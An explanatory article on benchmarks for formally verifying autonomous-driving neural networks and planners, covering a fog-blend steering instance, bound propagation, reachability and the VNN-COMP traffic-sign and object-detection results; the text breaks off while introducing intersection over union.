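# Benchmarks for the formal verification of autonomous-driving perception and planning, and what real deployment adds

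## What is verified in a driving system and how a verification benchmark is built

Formal verification uses mathematical computation to prove that a system has some property for every input in a stated set. In autonomous driving, researchers apply it to single components, such as a neural network that classifies traffic signs or a program that decides when to change lanes, and sometimes to a component together with the motion of the car it steers. The usual alternative is testing, which can expose faults but covers only the inputs that engineers choose to run. Since 2020, a yearly competition has compared verification tools on published collections of problems, called benchmarks, several of which come from driving.

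### From sensors to steering

A driving system turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical arrangement as a pipeline. Cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply the raw data. Localisation combines that data with a map to estimate the car's position and heading. Perception detects and classifies surrounding objects, estimates their positions and speeds, and finds the drivable area. Prediction forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds, planning picks a trajectory, and control converts it into commands.

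Neural networks handle most of perception and much of prediction, because nobody knows how to write rules by hand that recognise a pedestrian from pixels. Control is usually ordinary code, often a feedback law that fits on a page. Planning combines hand-written rules and numerical optimisation with learned components that propose or rank trajectories. Which parts are learned varies by developer.

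That division has weakened. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain from camera to actuators, including thousands of lines of rule-based C++, with a single neural network. Developers call such a system end-to-end because they train all of it together. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that these systems still have internal structure, and that they are end-to-end because their parts learn jointly around the final driving behaviour. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a design between a divided system and a single undivided network. Its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a large learned model whose sensor encoder still outputs recognisable objects, alongside embeddings (lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning), and lists safety checks during driving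 among the benefits.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned against competitors' reliance on a single end-to-end system because even the largest models hallucinate and a car in traffic cannot retry a bad output. He has a commercial interest in that view, but the concern about end-to-end systems also applies to verification. An intermediate quantity such as "distance to the lane centre" gives the verifier something to state a property about. Without such quantities, properties can only be stated in terms of input pixels and output steering.

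*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes the driving system as a loop. The camera produces an image, a network estimates the car's state from it, a controller issues a command, the car moves, and the next image depends on that movement. A closed-loop analysis covers this whole cycle. The properties people care about, such as "the car never leaves its lane", depend on the whole loop, but most benchmarks examine one component on one input at a time because that is what the tools can handle. Perception networks can have billions of parameters, which Mitra and colleagues think rules out formal verification for most realistic state-of-the-art ones.

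### Why test driving is weak evidence

The obvious way to find out whether all this is safe is to drive a great deal and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how much driving that would take. Let $R$ be the probability that a car completes one mile without a fatal failure, and assume that it is the same for every mile. The probability of $n$ clean miles in a row is then $R^n$, and a fleet that has driven $n$ clean miles can claim a reliability of at least $R$ with confidence

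$$C = 1 - R^n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

Road traffic in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the probability of driving a mile without a death was $R = 1 - 1.09\times10^{-8}$. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than this, an autonomous fleet would have to drive $n \approx 275$ million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected if the rate matched the human one.

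When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure. The company still says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths in the areas where it operates. Its total also combines many software and hardware releases, whereas the formula assumes a single $R$. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) sees nothing dated in Kalra and Paddock's questions or calculations, and adds that two aerospace papers, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini, had reached the same conclusion long before.

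The argument applies only to rare events. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a few million failure-free miles would be enough for injuries and ordinary crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million Waymo miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

A crash rate is an average over the traffic and weather the fleet encountered. It can't show whether the steering works correctly at every density of fog, including densities in which no car has driven. A proof can show this for a precisely defined set of inputs, but it doesn't provide a crash rate, so it can't replace road testing.

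### Building an instance from a camera image

A verifier, the tool that does the proving, requires a precise specification, also called a property. A specification consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet whenever the inputs satisfy the first. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a specification, a network and a time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances.

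The instance below adapts a driving example from *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026), which supplies nearly all the parts needed.

Ghalan and colleagues' benchmark starts with a network that steers a simulated Tesla Model 3 in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using images from a single front camera. The smallest version takes a colour image of 84 by 28 pixels and has three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers, and 5,152 ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Verification takes more computation as networks grow, so the researchers first trained a large network of about 107,000 ReLUs to drive, then trained smaller ones to imitate it, and verified only the smaller ones.

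Next comes the perturbation set, the collection of changed images over which the property has to hold. The customary choice is a pixel ball: each of the image's 7,056 numbers (84 × 28 pixels in three colours) may shift independently by up to some small amount $\epsilon$. This is easy to write down and physically odd. As Ghalan and colleagues point out, a ball large enough to contain a night-time view of the road also contains images that no camera can form, so a bound over the ball is a poor guide to night driving. They instead render the same view twice from an identical camera position, once in clear weather and once in, say, fog, and take every blend of the two:

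$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

The blend replaces 7,056 unknown numbers with one, $s$. Because the blend is linear in $s$, one can add it to the front of the network as an extra layer and give the verifier a network with a single input. A proof about $x(s)$ cannot establish whether a half-and-half blend changes the steering the way real thin fog would, which has to be tested empirically.

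The output condition takes some physics. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m with its mirrors, which leaves a centred car 0.668 m to spare on either side. If a car with wheelbase $L$ travels at speed $v$ and holds a small steering error $\Delta\delta$ for $T$ seconds, it drifts sideways by

$$y = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta.$$

Ghalan and colleagues use $v = 8.94$ m/s (20 miles per hour) and $L = 3.005$ m. Setting $y$ to 0.668 m, they arrive at a tolerance of 0.0120 of the network's full steering range of 70 degrees, or 0.84 degrees. Working back from those numbers, $T$ must be about 1.85 seconds. This is the soft spot in the derivation, since $T$ is a constant that they fitted to one simulated highway, and the tolerance shrinks with its square. The condition for our instance is then that the steering output for $x(s)$ differs from the output for the clear image by at most 0.0120,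 whatever the value of $s$. (That is stricter than the criterion in the paper, which concerns deviations that last over many frames.)

Finally, each instance needs a time limit. VNN-COMP caps the sum of all limits in a benchmark at six hours, which allows, for example, 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. We can turn our instance into a benchmark by giving it 3.6 minutes and repeating the construction at 99 more camera positions along the road.

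The competition's file format describes a counterexample to the property, which is an $s$ between 0 and 1 for which the steering differs by more than 0.0120. A verifier proves the property by showing that no such $s$ exists.

Steering is a convenient case because lane width supplies a limit. Perception often has no comparable limit. Mitra and colleagues list the lack of formal specifications among the main reasons perception networks are hard to verify, because it isn't realistic to define lane markings, let alone a pedestrian, by pixel colour. Benchmark designers commonly use local robustness instead. They take an image with a known answer and require that the network's answer stay acceptable under all small changes to the image. For a sign classifier, the correct class must keep the highest score over the whole perturbation set.

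Local robustness requires a network's output to stay consistent with a reference, so its value depends on whether the reference is correct. If the designer uses the network's own answer instead of the true label, a network that is consistently wrong will pass. The steering instance has the same weakness because it compares steering in fog with steering in clear weather, and the proof can succeed even if the clear-weather command would steer the car off the road. Ghalan and colleagues also drove each network in the simulator, which covers this gap for the conditions they drove.

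Verification benchmarks differ from the usual benchmarks in autonomous driving, which rank driving systems by average performance. A driving dataset scores a network by its average over labelled recordings, and a simulator leaderboard averages each system's results for progress, collisions and traffic violations over a set of routes. A network could classify 99% of a dataset correctly and still fail the robustness instance built around each correctly classified image, because one misclassified point in the perturbation set is enough to fail an instance. VNN-COMP ranks verifiers, and a tool earns as much for a correct counterexample as for a correct proof. A network may therefore have failed most of the instances in a driving benchmark even when the competition report gives a high share as solved.

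### Proofs, counterexamples and bounds

A verifier either proves that the property holds, finds a counterexample (a concrete input from the set that breaks the output condition), or gives no answer because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse. A timeout leaves the property undecided and is not even weak evidence that it holds.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given unlimited time, it decides every instance. Soundness matters more for safety because a missing answer is useless but, unlike a wrong proof, not dangerous. Soundness is also harder to check from outside. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once on that input, but no single run can confirm a proof. Trusting a proof therefore means trusting the tool and its arithmetic, since rounding errors can invalidate an argument that is correct on paper.

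The main technique for neural networks is bound propagation. The verifier takes a range of inputs, pushes it through the layers one at a time, and arrives at a range that the output cannot leave. A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how this works and where it falls short. Let the input $x$ lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and let

$$y = \text{ReLU}(2x-1) + \text{ReLU}(1-2x).$$

Suppose the property is that $y$ never exceeds 0.3. For $x$ in $[0.4, 0.6]$, both $2x-1$ and $1-2x$ lie in $[-0.2, 0.2]$. Each ReLU cuts off the negative part and leaves $[0, 0.2]$. Adding the two ranges gives $y$ in $[0, 0.4]$. This bound is correct, but because 0.4 is more than 0.3, it neither proves nor disproves the property.

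The property does hold. The two ReLUs can't both reach 0.2, because one is positive only when the other is zero, but interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds each ReLU separately. Splitting the input range at $x = 0.5$ solves the problem. On the left half, $2x-1$ is never positive, so the first ReLU contributes nothing and the second at most 0.2. On the right half, the roles are reversed. The two halves cover every input, and $y$ is at most 0.2 in both, so the property is proved. If the property were $y \le 0.1$, the input $x = 0.4$ would be a counterexample, because it gives $y = 0.2$.

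Branch and bound repeatedly splits a problem and bounds each part until every part has a proof or one yields a counterexample. The verifier can split the input range, which is practical when there is one unknown such as the fog strength $s$, or it can split on a ReLU, treating positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and an exact solver can decide each case, which makes such methods complete for ReLU networks. But fifty undecided ReLUs can produce $2^{50}$ cases, about a thousand trillion.

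Better bounds save splits. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP in 2026, carries straight-line bounds through the network in place of plain intervals and combines them with branch and bound, as Ladner and colleagues describe. In the small example this pays off at once. For $z$ between −0.2 and 0.2, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the line $(z+0.2)/2$. Write $z$ for $2x-1$, so that the other ReLU receives $-z$, and add the two lines:

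$$y \le \frac{z+0.2}{2} + \frac{-z+0.2}{2} = 0.2.$$

The $z$ cancels, and the proof needs no split. On real networks the cancellation is only partial, and the remaining slack tends to build up from layer to layer.

### Model checking and reachability

Ordinary decision code calls for other methods, such as model checking. The analyst describes the program as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, and the model checker explores every state that the rules allow. Take a toy lane-change planner with four modes (follow, prepare, change, abort), a flag for whether the neighbouring lane is free and another for the indicator, which makes 16 states. The property to verify is that the planner never enters "change" while the neighbouring lane is occupied. If the planner reads the lane flag in one step and moves in the next, the checker will find a run in which another car fills the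 gap between those steps, and it returns that run as a step-by-step counterexample. Road tests could miss such a sequence for years. The number of states grows quickly, however. Forty yes-or-no variables give about a trillion combinations, so analysts simplify the model, and the result then applies to the simplified version. Model checking can also be probabilistic. Mitra and colleagues describe work in which researchers measured how often a perception network confuses one class with another, put those error rates into the model, and computed the probability that the system ever reaches a bad state.

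For position and speed, which vary continuously, the counterpart is reachability analysis. It computes the reachable set, which is all the states the system can reach from given starting states, and checks whether that set includes anything forbidden. Suppose a car is between 20 and 22 m behind a slower vehicle and closing at between 4 and 5 m/s, with both speeds constant. The gap is between 15 and 18 m after one second, 10 and 14 m after two, and 5 and 10 m after three. After four seconds it is between 0 and 6 m, so the analysis can no longer rule out a collision. For realistic vehicle dynamics nobody can compute the set exactly, so tools compute a larger one that certainly contains it. If the larger set stays clear of the obstacle, so does the car. If it touches the obstacle, a collision may be possible, or the overestimate may just be too large. When a neural network controls the car,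 the tool alternates between bounding the network's output and bounding the car's movement, and the overestimate from each step carries into the next. A camera makes the analysis harder still, because it then needs a mathematical description of which images the car could receive at each position.

### Three questions for every result

The same three questions apply to all of these methods: which inputs the result covers, which property the tool checked, and which system the result is about. If a verifier proves the fog instance, the result covers the blends of one clear and one foggy rendering from a single camera position. The property is that steering stays within 0.84 degrees of its clear-weather value. The system is a network of 5,152 ReLUs that steers a simulated car while a separate controller holds the speed at 20 miles per hour.

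## Traffic-sign classifiers in the neural network verification competition

VNN-COMP is held every year. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, researchers proposed and discussed benchmarks between April and June, developers submitted their verifiers by mid-July, and the organisers ran all of them on rented Amazon servers of equal cost. The final ranking has thirteen tools, and the 30 benchmarks contain 3,618 instances, 45 of which concern classifiers for German road signs. Although this task is about as simple as perception in driving gets, the tools found many counterexamples and no proofs.

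### What the rules select for

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. If an answer is right with probability $p$, giving it raises the expected score only when $10p > 150(1-p)$, which means $p > 0.9375$. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 points, so a benchmark of 12 instances counts as much as one of 1,080. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that in 2024 the organisers dropped an earlier bonus for fast answers, so speed has since mattered only for meeting the time limit.

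The 2024 edition also introduced two scored tracks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the tool teams vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. This gives teams a reason to favour problems that their own tools can handle, though the vote was not very selective in 2026, when 24 of the 30 benchmarks reached the regular track. Ladner and colleagues' overview table puts the traffic-sign benchmark in the extended track, while their result tables put it in the regular one. The organisers counted it as regular, since α,β-CROWN's regular-track total of 2,344 adds up only if it includes 100 points for traffic signs. So under the voting rule, at least half of the teams voted for the benchmark, although only three tools solved any of it.

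Those who propose benchmarks influence the competition more than those who vote on them. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks and came second on three of them. For a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, it discarded every instance that a basic version of its own method could already prove. For a benchmark of vision transformers, it also discarded the instances in which a standard attack found a counterexample. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, built another benchmark by running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network and sampling from the easy, slow and unsolved cases. These are sensible ways to find informative problems, but they select instances near the limit of current tools, and often of one tool in particular. The share of instances solved therefore doesn't show what share of realistic questions verifiers can answer.

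The six-hour cap on each benchmark encourages short queries. The oldest benchmark, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has properties that originally took from seconds to days to check. To fit 186 of them into six hours, the organisers allow 116 seconds each. Two of the 2026 benchmarks exceed the cap, with budgets of 11.5 and 15 hours.

Benchmark designers shrink networks for similar reasons. The vision transformer benchmark uses fewer layers and attention heads, and an object-detection benchmark replaces most of the detector with a much smaller network. But even a huge network can be tractable if the input set is small. The competition also includes VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances, which range from altering a single pixel to altering all of them.

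The organisers say they aim to compare verifiers objectively by scalability and speed, and simple standard problems suit that aim. Every tool reads the same file formats and runs on equally priced hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that teams also fix their tools' settings before the final test sets become public. This prevents them from tuning a tool to the exact instances. A reduced transformer lets developers work on an unfamiliar type of layer in a network small enough for their tools to handle. Some benchmarks are entirely synthetic and have answers that the proposers know in advance, which helps catch wrong proofs. This would be impossible to arrange with a network from a real car.

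### Three networks, nine images and five radii

Andreea Postovan and Mădălina Erașcu, of the West University of Timișoara, released the traffic-sign benchmark in May 2023 and described it that year in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*. They trained the networks on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public dataset of sign photographs in 43 classes. The photographs vary in perspective, shade, colour fading and lighting, as one would expect outdoors.

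The networks are binarized, meaning that nearly all their weights, and the signals passed between layers, are either +1 or −1. This is useful in a car because it makes the networks smaller. The largest of the three takes about 226 KiB in binary form, compared with 6,932 KiB with ordinary 32-bit numbers. Postovan and Erașcu also tested the two networks that take larger images on Belgian and Chinese signs, keeping only the classes that also exist in the German set.

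| Input image | Parameters | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 1,775,264 | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48 × 48 pixels | 905,120 | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
| 30 × 30 pixels | 1,005,584 | 81.54% | not given | not given |

For each network, Postovan and Erașcu drew three test images at random and set five perturbation radii, $\epsilon = 1, 3, 5, 10$ and $15$. Three networks, three images and five radii make 45 instances, which fill the six hours exactly at 480 seconds each. These radii make sense only if pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so the largest is about 6% of the full range.

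Take one image $x^0$ for the network with the smallest input. It has 30 × 30 pixels in three colours, or 2,700 numbers. The network computes 43 scores $y_0, \dots, y_{42}$ and reports the class with the highest. If $c$ is the class of the sign and $\epsilon = 3$, the query is whether any image $x$ satisfies

$$|x_i - x^0_i| \le 3 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, 2700 \qquad\text{and}\qquad y_j(x) \ge y_c(x) \ \text{ for some } j \ne c.$$

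An image that meets both conditions is a counterexample. To prove robustness, a verifier has to rule out all 42 other classes for every image in the set.

### Why binarized networks are hard to verify

A binarized layer replaces the ReLU with a sign function, which outputs +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. If bound propagation has narrowed a neuron's input to between −0.01 and 0.01, a ReLU would turn this into a range from 0 to 0.01, and the verifier would lose almost no precision. The sign function turns it into the full range from −1 to 1. Making the perturbation ten times smaller doesn't help if zero is still inside the input range. When a neuron in the next layer adds up several hundred of these outputs and 50 of them are undecided, its input is uncertain by 50 in either direction.

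Straight-line bounds, which worked for the earlier two-ReLU example, help much less with a function that jumps. A line that stays above the sign function on this interval can start at −1 on the left edge, but it has to reach 1 by the time the input reaches zero. At the right edge it is therefore at 3, three times the function's largest value.

Jumps also make counterexamples harder to find. The usual attack uses the gradient to change each pixel in the direction that most reduces the correct class's score. A sign function's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the gradient does not show which way to change the pixels unless the developers substitute an artificial slope.

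Postovan and Erașcu reviewed earlier work and found little that could verify the traffic-sign networks. One group had translated binarized networks into Boolean logic and checked them with a logic solver, but only for networks that read black-and-white digits and had no convolutional layers. Another had extended the verifier Marabou to support sign functions, but not binarized convolutions. According to the competition's organisers, no tool from the 2022 edition could have handled the traffic-sign benchmark.

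### The results in 2023 and 2026

In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 instances. Vibecheck, a verifier that a Stony Brook University team wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, found 22, and the French tool PyRAT found one. No tool proved any instance. The other ten tools in the ranking solved no instances, including SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that finds counterexamples with gradient attacks and did well with them on several ReLU benchmarks.

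Three years earlier, four of seven tools could answer at least some instances. Postovan and Erașcu report that α,β-CROWN answered 39, three of which brought penalties because the answer was wrong or the counterexample was missing. The other 36 were correct, the same number as in 2026, although the images may not have been the same. Marabou gave 18 correct answers and one wrong one. At the 2026 rates, α,β-CROWN would have scored $360 - 450 = -90$ points and Marabou $180 - 150 = 30$, so the tool with half as many correct answers would have won. The visible improvement since then is in reliability, since α,β-CROWN received no penalty on this benchmark in 2026.

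The tools proved none of the 45 properties, mostly because the properties are false. α,β-CROWN's counterexamples show this for at least 36 of them. That leaves at most nine, each of which may be true but too hard to prove, or false with a counterexample that α,β-CROWN failed to find within eight minutes.

The totals also imply that for most of the sampled signs, a change of three brightness levels out of 255, which a person would hardly notice, is enough to alter the classification. An image that fails at one radius fails at every larger one, because the larger perturbation set contains the smaller. With nine images, the radii 5, 10 and 15 can account for at most 27 of the 36 counterexamples, so at least nine must be at radii 1 and 3. Since any image that fails at 1 also fails at 3, at least five of the nine images fail at radius 3.

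This reading may be flawed because Ladner and colleagues, in describing the sampling, do not mention checking that the network classifies the original image correctly. If the query uses the true label, a misclassified image is its own counterexample at all five radii. At the accuracies in the table, the expected number of such images among the nine is 0.8, or about four instances, so misclassification could explain only a small part of the 36.

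Many of the counterexamples were to be expected, given the size of the radii. Kaulen's benchmark offers a rough comparison. He trained its networks specifically to be provably robust, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. At a radius of 2 out of 255, one of these networks classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0%. At a radius of 8, the figures for another network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. Of the 45 traffic-sign instances, 18 use even larger radii of 10 and 15, and nothing in the traffic-sign benchmark's description suggests that its networks had any robustness training.

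The tools' contribution to the poor results is the hardest to isolate. The number of parameters is unlikely to be the cause, since α,β-CROWN solved all 150 instances of a malware-classification benchmark with ReLU networks of up to 1.5 million parameters, and proved 121 of them. The sign functions are the obvious explanation, but the malware networks may instead be more robust at the radii chosen for them. Testing a ReLU network trained on the same road signs, with the same images and radii, would help to separate the two explanations.

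### The same property on a real road

Postovan and Erașcu motivate their benchmark with occlusion, weather, lighting and ageing, but the perturbation set contains very little of this. A splash of mud might cover 6 × 6 pixels of the 30 × 30 image, or 4% of it, and darken white paint from a brightness of 220 to 80. Each affected pixel would change by 140, more than nine times the largest radius, so the muddy sign would lie far outside the set. The set does include faint patterns in which all 2,700 numbers in the image shift independently, including the combination that is worst for the network. Mud and rust won't produce such a pattern, though an attacker who could edit the digital image might.

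The competition's file format could already express a better property, in which the pixels inside a 6 × 6 patch can take any value from 0 to 255 and all the others stay fixed. This leaves 108 input values free to vary instead of 2,700. But the patch fits into the image in 25 × 25 = 625 positions, so at 480 seconds per position, checking a single sign could take 83 hours, nearly fourteen times the limit for a whole benchmark.

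A pixel-wise set is even less suited to changes in viewing angle. When the image of a sign moves sideways by one pixel, pixels along the edge of its red border can switch between red and white, a change much larger than 15, although the sign looks the same to a person. MetaRoom, another VNN-COMP benchmark, models camera movement. Its perturbation set is the range of values that each pixel takes as a camera moves through an indoor scene. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 instances, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 20 miles per hour covers in about a millionth of a second.

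One way around the problem is to have a second network generate the distortions. A benchmark on handwritten digits uses this approach for sheared images, and six tools solved all 72 instances, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. Such a proof covers only the distortions that the generating network can produce, so someone still has to check that these resemble real ones.

A car's camera also captures each sign many times. At 30 images a second and 50 km/h, it takes about 86 images over the last 40 metres. If the software combines its readings of these images, a mistake in one may be harmless, so a single-frame counterexample can overstate the danger. But combining the readings won't remove an error that they all share, such as one caused by mud on the sign. Specifying a property over several frames requires applying the same network several times. The first version of the competition's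 specification language couldn't express that, but the version released in 2026 can, and Ladner and colleagues hope that it will encourage more difficult proposals.

Map data can provide a second check. If the map gives a limit of 50 km/h and the classifier outputs 80, a conservative planner can keep to 50. The map can't provide this check for a temporary sign that a road crew put up that morning, so the classifier's robustness matters more for temporary signs than for mapped ones.

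The query also treats all 42 possible mistakes as equally bad. Reading a 30 km/h sign as 20 would delay the car slightly, while reading it as 120 could kill someone. An engineer could keep only the dangerous confusions in the output condition, which for a 30 km/h sign might be the six higher speed limits in the German dataset. Excluding six rival classes instead of 42 makes the property weaker and easier to prove, and closer to what matters for safety. Existing tools could check it without modification.

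The benchmark assumes that the classifier receives a neatly cropped picture of a sign from one of its 43 classes. Postovan and Erașcu removed 39 of the Belgian dataset's 62 classes before testing because they have no German counterpart. On the road, the classifier will assign even an unfamiliar sign to one of its 43 classes, because it has no other option. It also depends on an earlier component to find the sign in the full camera image, and it never runs if that component misses the sign.

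## Object detection and road-scene segmentation

An object detector finds the signs that a classifier then identifies. It draws boxes around the objects in a camera image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. A segmentation network labels each pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Both are harder to verify than a classifier because they return hundreds of boxes or thousands of pixel labels instead of one answer, and someone has to decide which of these are allowed to be wrong.

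Luo, Ma and Han (2023), in *Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild*, argued that hardly any verification benchmarks came from driving, and that detection and segmentation in particular lacked them. They proposed one for each task. The segmentation benchmark uses photographs from a 2017 contest, named after the used-car dealer Carvana, in which entrants had to separate cars from their backgrounds. The detection benchmark uses CCTSDB, a Chinese dataset of road photographs with labelled traffic signs. Only the detection benchmark was still in VNN-COMP in 2026.

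### A patch that moves

Luo and colleagues chose to disturb a patch of the image, as a sticker or a splash of mud would, because they wanted something closer to real conditions than independent changes to every pixel.

A specification can fix a patch's position and let its colours vary, as in the earlier example of a 6 × 6 patch on a road sign, which had 108 unknowns. It can also fix the colours and let the patch move, which leaves two unknowns, the horizontal position $u$ and the vertical position $v$. Ladner and colleagues list two free inputs for the CCTSDB benchmark, so it probably uses a moving patch. However, they had no description of the benchmark when they published their report, and the two inputs could instead be, say, the patch's brightness and size.

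If the patch does move, the instance works as follows. The designer takes a photograph in which the detector finds a sign, chooses a small patch, and pastes it with its upper left corner at $(u, v)$. The property is that the detector still finds the sign wherever the patch lands within a given rectangle. To hand this to a verifier, the designer can build the pasting into the front of the network, as Ghalan and colleagues did with their fog blend. One way to do this is to compute how much of each pixel the patch covers. If the patch is $w$ pixels wide, with $w \ge 1$, it covers the following share of pixel column $i$, which runs from $i$ to $i+1$:

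$$c_i(u) = \text{clip}\big(\min(i+1-u,\; u+w-i)\big),$$

where clip turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1. A patch 3 pixels wide at $u = 10.4$ covers 60% of column 10, all of columns 11 and 12, and 40% of column 13. The same calculation for the rows, multiplied by the one for the columns, gives the covered share of each pixel, and the added layers mix the patch's colour with the original colour in that proportion. Ladner and colleagues do list a clipping operation among the network's components, which fits this design, although clipping has other uses too.

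In 2026 the benchmark had 39 instances. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV each solved all of them, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28.

Most of this success probably comes from the small number of unknowns. If the image has 64 × 64 pixels and a 3 × 3 patch may only sit at whole-pixel positions, there are 62 × 62 = 3,844 places to put it. A detector with about 100,000 parameters, the size that Ladner and colleagues give, might need a millisecond per image. Checking every position would then take about four seconds, well within the average time limit of almost six minutes, and would constitute a proof. A verifier is needed only if $u$ and $v$ vary continuously, and even then it can split the rectangle into smaller and smaller pieces, which takes little computation in two dimensions.

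Other results from the same year support this. SobolBox, a tool built around sample points spread over the input set, came twelfth of thirteen in the regular track. It still solved every instance of two benchmarks with two and four free inputs, but none in the YOLO benchmark described below, which has thousands of free inputs.

Tools have improved somewhat since 2023, mostly in what they can load. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reproduces each team's list of the benchmarks it entered. Six of the seven lists contain no detection benchmark, and the seventh, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains every benchmark. By 2026, six tools scored points in the extended track, which now includes CCTSDB. Four of them solved all 39 CCTSDB instances and the other two solved none. This split suggests that the main obstacle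 was supporting the network's operations, and that the search was easy for any tool that supported them.

The 28 counterexamples matter more to a carmaker than the perfect scores. If the two inputs are the patch's position, then in 28 of 39 cases a patch in at least one place breaks the detection property. How bad this is depends on where the patch lands, since one over the middle of the sign would also hide it from people, while one on the sky should make no difference. A designer could separate these cases by restricting the rectangle to positions that leave the sign visible.

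### One good box is enough

The competition's other detection benchmark, from the team behind α,β-CROWN, lets the whole image vary. It uses the team's reduced version of YOLOv2 ("You Only Look Once"), a network that predicts all boxes in one pass. The input is an image of 52 × 52 pixels in three colours, or 8,112 numbers. The network divides the image into 13 × 13 cells of 4 × 4 pixels and predicts five boxes per cell, or 845 in total. Each box has 25 numbers for its position, size, confidence and class.

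As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the property holds if, for every permitted change to the image, at least one box predicts the same object with a confidence above a preset threshold. Write $p_i(x)$ for the confidence of box $i$ on image $x$, $\theta$ for the threshold and $k$ for the object's class. Then the condition is

$$\text{for every } x \text{ in the set, there is a box } i \text{ with } p_i(x) > \theta \text{ and } \text{class}_i(x) = k.$$

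The box can differ from image to image, which makes the property easier to satisfy and a little harder to prove. Suppose the perturbation is a single number $t$ between 0 and 1, and two boxes have the right class, with confidences $0.7 - 0.4t$ and $0.4 + 0.3t$. With a threshold of 0.5, neither box passes for all $t$, since the first falls to 0.3 and the second starts at 0.4. A verifier that looks for one box that passes for all $t$ will fail. If it splits the range at $t = 0.4$, it can prove the property, because the first box stays at 0.54 or above for $t \leq 0.4$ and the second stays at 0.52 or above for $t \geq 0.4$.

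α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances. Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each, PyRAT 50 and SuperSimple 8. No tool found a counterexample, and α,β-CROWN left six instances undecided.

This is nearly the reverse of the traffic-sign results, for several possible reasons. The team trained the detector on adversarially perturbed images, which usually makes a network more robust. The network uses ReLUs and sigmoids instead of sign functions. The property is also lenient, and the team may have removed instances with known counterexamples, as it did for its vision transformers.

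This condition is lenient. In an image of a cyclist in the car's lane, one confident "cyclist" box satisfies it, whatever the other 844 boxes contain. One of those boxes may falsely report a lorry across the road and make the car brake hard. The detector may also miss a pedestrian standing next to the cyclist and still pass, because the instance covers only the cyclist. The description mentions no minimum overlap between the box and the cyclist. Unless the benchmark files add one, a "cyclist" box on the opposite pavement would count as a success, and the planner would treat the lane as free.

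A separate property could rule out phantom objects by requiring every box away from a real object to stay below the confidence threshold. Its logical form is simpler, because a verifier can bound each box separately instead of checking that at least one of several boxes detects the object. But one spurious box out of hundreds is enough to refute it, so a detector that passes the existing benchmark could easily fail this one.

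### Measuring where a box is

The usual way to require a well-placed box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}.$$

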